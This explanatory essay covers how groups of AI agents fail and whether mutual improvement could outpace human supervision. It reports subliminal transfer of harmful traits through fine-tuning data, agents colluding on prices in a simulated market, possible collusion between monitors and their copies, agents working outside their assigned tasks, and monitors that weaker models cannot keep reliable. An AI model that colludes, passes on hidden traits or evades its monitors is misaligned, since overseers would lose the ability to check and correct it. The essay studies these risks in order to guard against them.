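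Lai and colleagues then asked the agents to write sentences containing seven unrelated words. Pairs that had chosen each other gave valid answers 94.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a single agent that made the same number of attempts. But the pairs' sentences were not significantly more varied unless the researchers paired agents whose earlier conversations had been furthest apart. Separate conversations gave the copies different material, which they could use when they later met.

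### Traits hidden in numbers

In all these failures, someone reading the messages can at least notice that something has changed. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes a failure that leaves no visible sign. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

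Harmful behavior, a more worrying trait, spread the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the data it generated. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

The effect depends on the two models having the same starting weights. A simplified network with two weights shows why. Its preference for owls depends only on the second weight, while its output on number lists depends on both: it rises by 2 for each unit added to the first weight and by 1 for each unit added to the second. The teacher's second weight goes up by 1, which makes it like owls more and also raises its number output by 1. Training moves each of the student's weights by

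learning rate × gap between the outputs × effect of that weight on the output

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 and the second by 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The student's preference for owls is now slightly stronger, although it trained only on numbers. In a network where the second weight lowers the number output, the same training would push that weight down.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher takes a small training step towards some trait, then a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from that trait. The proof covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

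The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. It also disappeared when the researchers put the number lists in a model's input instead of training on them. So a conversation alone would not pass on a trait this way, but methods that train copies of one model on each other's answers supply both the shared base model and the training that the effect needs.

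Researchers still dispute how common the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in small Qwen and Gemma models. It argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, updating all the weights would avoid the problem in language models. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the argument relies on models with public weights.

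### Common causes and tested remedies

All four failures begin with something small: a sampling error, a convenient abbreviation, a narrow majority or a slight change in weights. Machines then pass it on to other machines, and nothing outside the exchange corrects it. Identical copies often make this worse because they have the same tendencies. But learning from machine-made material does not by itself cause failure. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games, but the rules of Go determined every result.

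Several remedies add an outside influence of this kind. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, their language model got only slightly worse. Facebook's fixed partner was also an outside influence, in its case on language, and so was the frozen model that rated exchanges in Kuba and colleagues' self-play. Choosing among the machine-made examples can help too. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* selected training images for their variety, which improved the next models' images and reduced collapse.

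Filtering is of limited use against subliminal learning because the trait isn't in anything a filter could recognise. Using a teacher with a different origin from the student's works better. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) also found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts in the training data, usually suppressed the effect.

The remedies for conformity are the least tested. Splitting a large population of machines into separate groups would let the groups reach different conclusions, as people did in Baronchelli's earlier experiments when the network limited whom they met. This would preserve variety but wouldn't identify which group is right.

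Some remedies also reduce performance. Facebook's readable negotiators scored lower than those that had drifted from English, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' agents could treat the alien in time only by using their code. A developer who wants agents to stay readable may therefore have to reward readability or give them longer to communicate, and accept that a less readable team could work faster.

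## Could mutual improvement speed up beyond human supervision?

### Good's argument

Turing expected thinking machines to overtake people but did not explain how they would keep getting better. Good offered an explanation in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

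The definition implies the first step but not the explosion. If each new machine were half as big an advance as the one before, an endless series would add up to just twice the first advance. Good didn't estimate how large the steps would be or how long each would take. He expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines working closely together, which fairly describes AI research in 2026.

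### The arithmetic of the pile

Turing's comparison between minds and nuclear piles gives a way to state what an explosion requires. Suppose that each improvement to a group of machines leads, on average, to m more improvements of the same size. Those lead to m² more, and so on. If m is below 1, the total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

| m | Total improvements, counting the first |
|---|---|
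| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Small changes in m have large effects on the total when m is close to 1. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10.

The totals are averages, and any single chain can differ from them by chance. At m = 1.1, if follow-up improvements arrive independently at random, one improvement has only about an 18% chance of starting an endless chain, and most chains die out early. But a laboratory makes far more than ten improvements, and even ten separate ones have an 86% chance of starting at least one endless chain.

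The size of the improvements matters too. If each improvement leads to two more that are each a third as large, the number of improvements grows without limit, but the total gain is only three times the first improvement (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3).

The value of m also doesn't determine the speed. At m = 1.1, the number of improvements per round doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about seven years if a round takes a year and about seven weeks if it takes a week. Nuclear engineers rely on a delay between rounds of fission to control reactors. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons from splitting uranium emerge late, by seconds or more, but a reactor that needs them to sustain its chain reaction changes power slowly enough for its operators to control it. In AI research, slow experiments and human reviews could provide a similar delay.

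Suppose an improvement lets a group of machines try 20 new ideas, one idea in 20 works, and the machines recognise 80% of the ideas that work. Then m is 20 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.8. Doubling the attempts to 40 would raise m to 1.6. But if the easy ideas have run out and only one in 50 works, 40 attempts give an m of 0.64. If the machines also accept some wrong ideas, m falls further, because later work builds on those ideas.

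A reliable verifier therefore raises m. So do partners who know different things, and improvements that make the machines better at research. Shared blind spots and misunderstandings lower it. Most teams of agents so far have depended on carefully written prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that this won't last. Training agents to cooperate could raise m by reducing misunderstandings.

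### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff working there for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

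The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

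METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up.

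Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its version of the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts around then, so the recent doubling comes on top of that earlier acceleration. METR thinks causes other than AI probably also contributed substantially to the acceleration in late 2025.

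A second figure comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a way to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work without people.

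To get these numbers, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July records into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Models can be biased when rating their own family's work, so ratings by people or another company's model would be a useful check.

People took part in the work behind both estimates, so neither isolates machines talking to machines. The estimates cover a researcher asking Claude to fix a bug as well as a team of agents trading discoveries overnight. In its summary of METR's findings, Globaia attributes the speed-up mainly to AI helping researchers. Models can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers describe "signs of life".

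The pile arithmetic shows that a doubling in the pace of progress proves little about an explosion. If people supply a steady flow of improvements and each leads to m more, total progress is 1/(1 − m) times what people would achieve alone, as long as m is below 1. A doubling fits an m of 0.5, at which progress would die away if people stopped contributing. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3, which would correspond to an m of 0.23 or 0.67. These aren't real estimates of m, because a laboratory whose m had just passed 1 would also double its pace at some point as it accelerated. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to see whether progress keeps accelerating when the human contribution doesn't grow.

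### Reasons it might slow down

Cotra (2026) works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* calculates that researchers would have to improve training methods two to three times as fast to double overall progress if computing power grows at its usual rate. This is because a model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods.

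Finding better methods takes researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). In a simple model that gives both equal importance, the rate of discovery is

R = √(L × C)

If C stays the same, doubling R takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers must now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

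Such reports are weak evidence. When Anthropic cited a staff survey about its models in February 2026, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked the company to explain what respondents to a later survey were asked and how long they spent answering.

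Cotra's calculation implies that AI is already helping researchers enormously, and that better models could soon help them much more. If this keeps compounding, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same formula implies that a tenfold increase in labour has only doubled progress, and that each further doubling of R would require another fourfold increase, even before ideas get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether each new generation of models speeds up researchers enough to overcome these diminishing returns.

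Experiments also take time, and conversation between agents doesn't shorten a month-long training run. If machines did 90% of the research instantly and the other 10% took as long as it does now, research would be ten times as fast, and only speeding up the remaining 10% could make it faster. Anthropic likewise writes in *When AI builds itself* that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people, depends on having enough computing power. It adds that AI has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

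Another obstacle is that much research can't be verified quickly. A test suite can confirm that a program runs faster, but not that a research plan is worth a month of computing time. In Epoch AI's tests, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch applies to its own staff's work, which suggests that models are still unreliable judges of such questions.

Without a good test of quality, even large groups of agents can produce poor work. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game for people to play. The games were consistently bad, with inscrutable interfaces, and did not run at human speed. Giving the agents set roles or a chief executive made little difference. In groups of 80, agents running two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Some newer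 models avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, both shared code and merged most of its changes, so coordination may become less of an obstacle as models improve.

Diminishing returns could also stop an explosion after it has started. Suppose m is 1.2 in the first round and falls by 0.1 in every later round. Each round brings at least as many improvements as the last until m drops below 1, and then the process fades. One improvement would become about eight, counting the first, so progress would speed up a lot and then slow down.

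There is little sign of a slowdown yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Well-informed forecasts have also been too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns are good reasons to doubt that progress will accelerate forever, but nobody knows how capable models will be when these limits take effect.

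### How problems spread in groups

Even without an intelligence explosion, groups of machines can be harder to supervise than the same machines working separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents meant to compete may collude. Making each agent safe on its own does not necessarily prevent these failures.

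Mistakes that would be tolerable in one agent can build up in a network. If each agent has a 1% chance of adding a mistake that nobody later corrects, a result that passes through 69 agents is as likely to be wrong as right. Identical agents may also all make the same bad decision at once. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of the 2.4 million requests they sent.

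Anthropic also observed collusion. It put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where they all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Collusion is a particular problem for supervision because many safety methods use one model to monitor another, and Hammond and colleagues warn about collusion in such schemes. If a critic approved the work of its own copies in return for their approval, it would defeat the purpose of judged debate. The copies might do this without explicitly agreeing to, as the sellers did.

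Hammond and colleagues argue that a group can develop goals that don't belong to any single member. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes cases, documented by METR, in which OpenAI's agents cooperated outside their assigned tasks in 2026 and some gave up their own chance of success for the group. One agent at first questioned whether it was worth sacrificing its remaining running time. Other agents repeatedly encouraged it and eventually persuaded it to carry out an experiment that would effectively end its run.

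Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests three explanations. Developers train models to be agreeable, which may make them give in to pressure from other agents. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of cooperation and self-sacrifice. And some developers may have rewarded agents for a group's success during training. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses and that the behaviour isn't evidence of human feelings.

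The remedy would depend on which explanation is right. If agents give in to pressure, developers could train them to refuse persistent requests from their peers. If the cause is a reward for group success, developers would have to change the reward, and might lose some of the cooperation they wanted.

Groups of AI agents can also get better at ordinary work without behaving more ethically. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes 12 simulated consulting and software tasks on which organisations of AI agents improved their business scores but fell behind on ethics. A developer who measured only the business results would have concluded that the agents were making each other better.

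### How much people can check

Machines already do most of the supervising. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made in August 2026. One automatic system checks actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 records a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority reach a human reviewer.

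People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged records. If agents did ten times as much work and the number of reviewers stayed the same, people would see one in 20,000. Human review can still work if the monitors reliably rank the worst cases first, but people would rarely see the cases the monitors misjudge.

Monitors also have trouble with agents more capable than they are. In experiments by METR (2026), one model reviewed another's actions to detect whether it was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on its strength relative to the agent. To monitor its most capable model, a company can only use a weaker model or another copy, and a copy may have the same blind spots.

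### Proposed checks

The most important check is verification from outside the group. A single improvement could be verified by a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a test that the agents can't alter. Verifying a whole company takes independent evaluators, and Anthropic plans to bring them in from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

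METR's earlier work shows how such evaluators can help. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed that threshold.

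Outside evaluators depend on the company for access and need time. After the incident at OpenAI, METR called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave, but acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. If agents improve substantially in that time, the findings may describe a system that the company has already replaced. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Most tests examine one agent at a time, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that current evaluations fail to measure what agents can do, or tend to do, in groups.

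A second proposal is to keep messages between agents readable, so that people and monitors could notice an agent being pressured to end its own run or a pair of sellers fixing prices. Keeping messages readable takes deliberate effort, because agents under time pressure can develop codes that people can't follow. Readable messages would still miss some problems, since the sellers colluded without sending any, and subliminal learning can pass on a trait through training data that looks harmless. They are most useful together with records of what the agents did.

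Using varied models would reduce shared mistakes and favouritism but not eliminate them, just as it does when models act as judges. Variety can also make coordination harder, which would reduce both the risks and the benefits of the models working together.

The last proposal is to limit how many rounds of improvement machines can complete before a person has to approve the results. This works even if m is above 1. At m = 1.2, one improvement grows to about 32 after ten rounds and about 225 after 20. Stopping after ten rounds would let people test the changes and discard bad ones before the agents built on them. The limit should cover changes to weights, stored notes and tools, since any of these can carry an improvement or a mistake into the next round.

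Software can enforce such limits more reliably than a prompt can. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each represented a different person but shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings they tested, the groups did worse than one agent serving everyone. Software that prevented agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than retrying did. With a shared budget, a designated leader and clear priorities helped instead, so a rule that works for one kind of task may not work for another.

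A person's approval means little if the person can't understand what changed, and pausing for it puts a company at a disadvantage when competitors don't stop. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep people involved. A company that limits its agents to ten rounds may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to slow down together. That would reduce the competitive pressure, but developers would still need a way to verify that everyone was complying.
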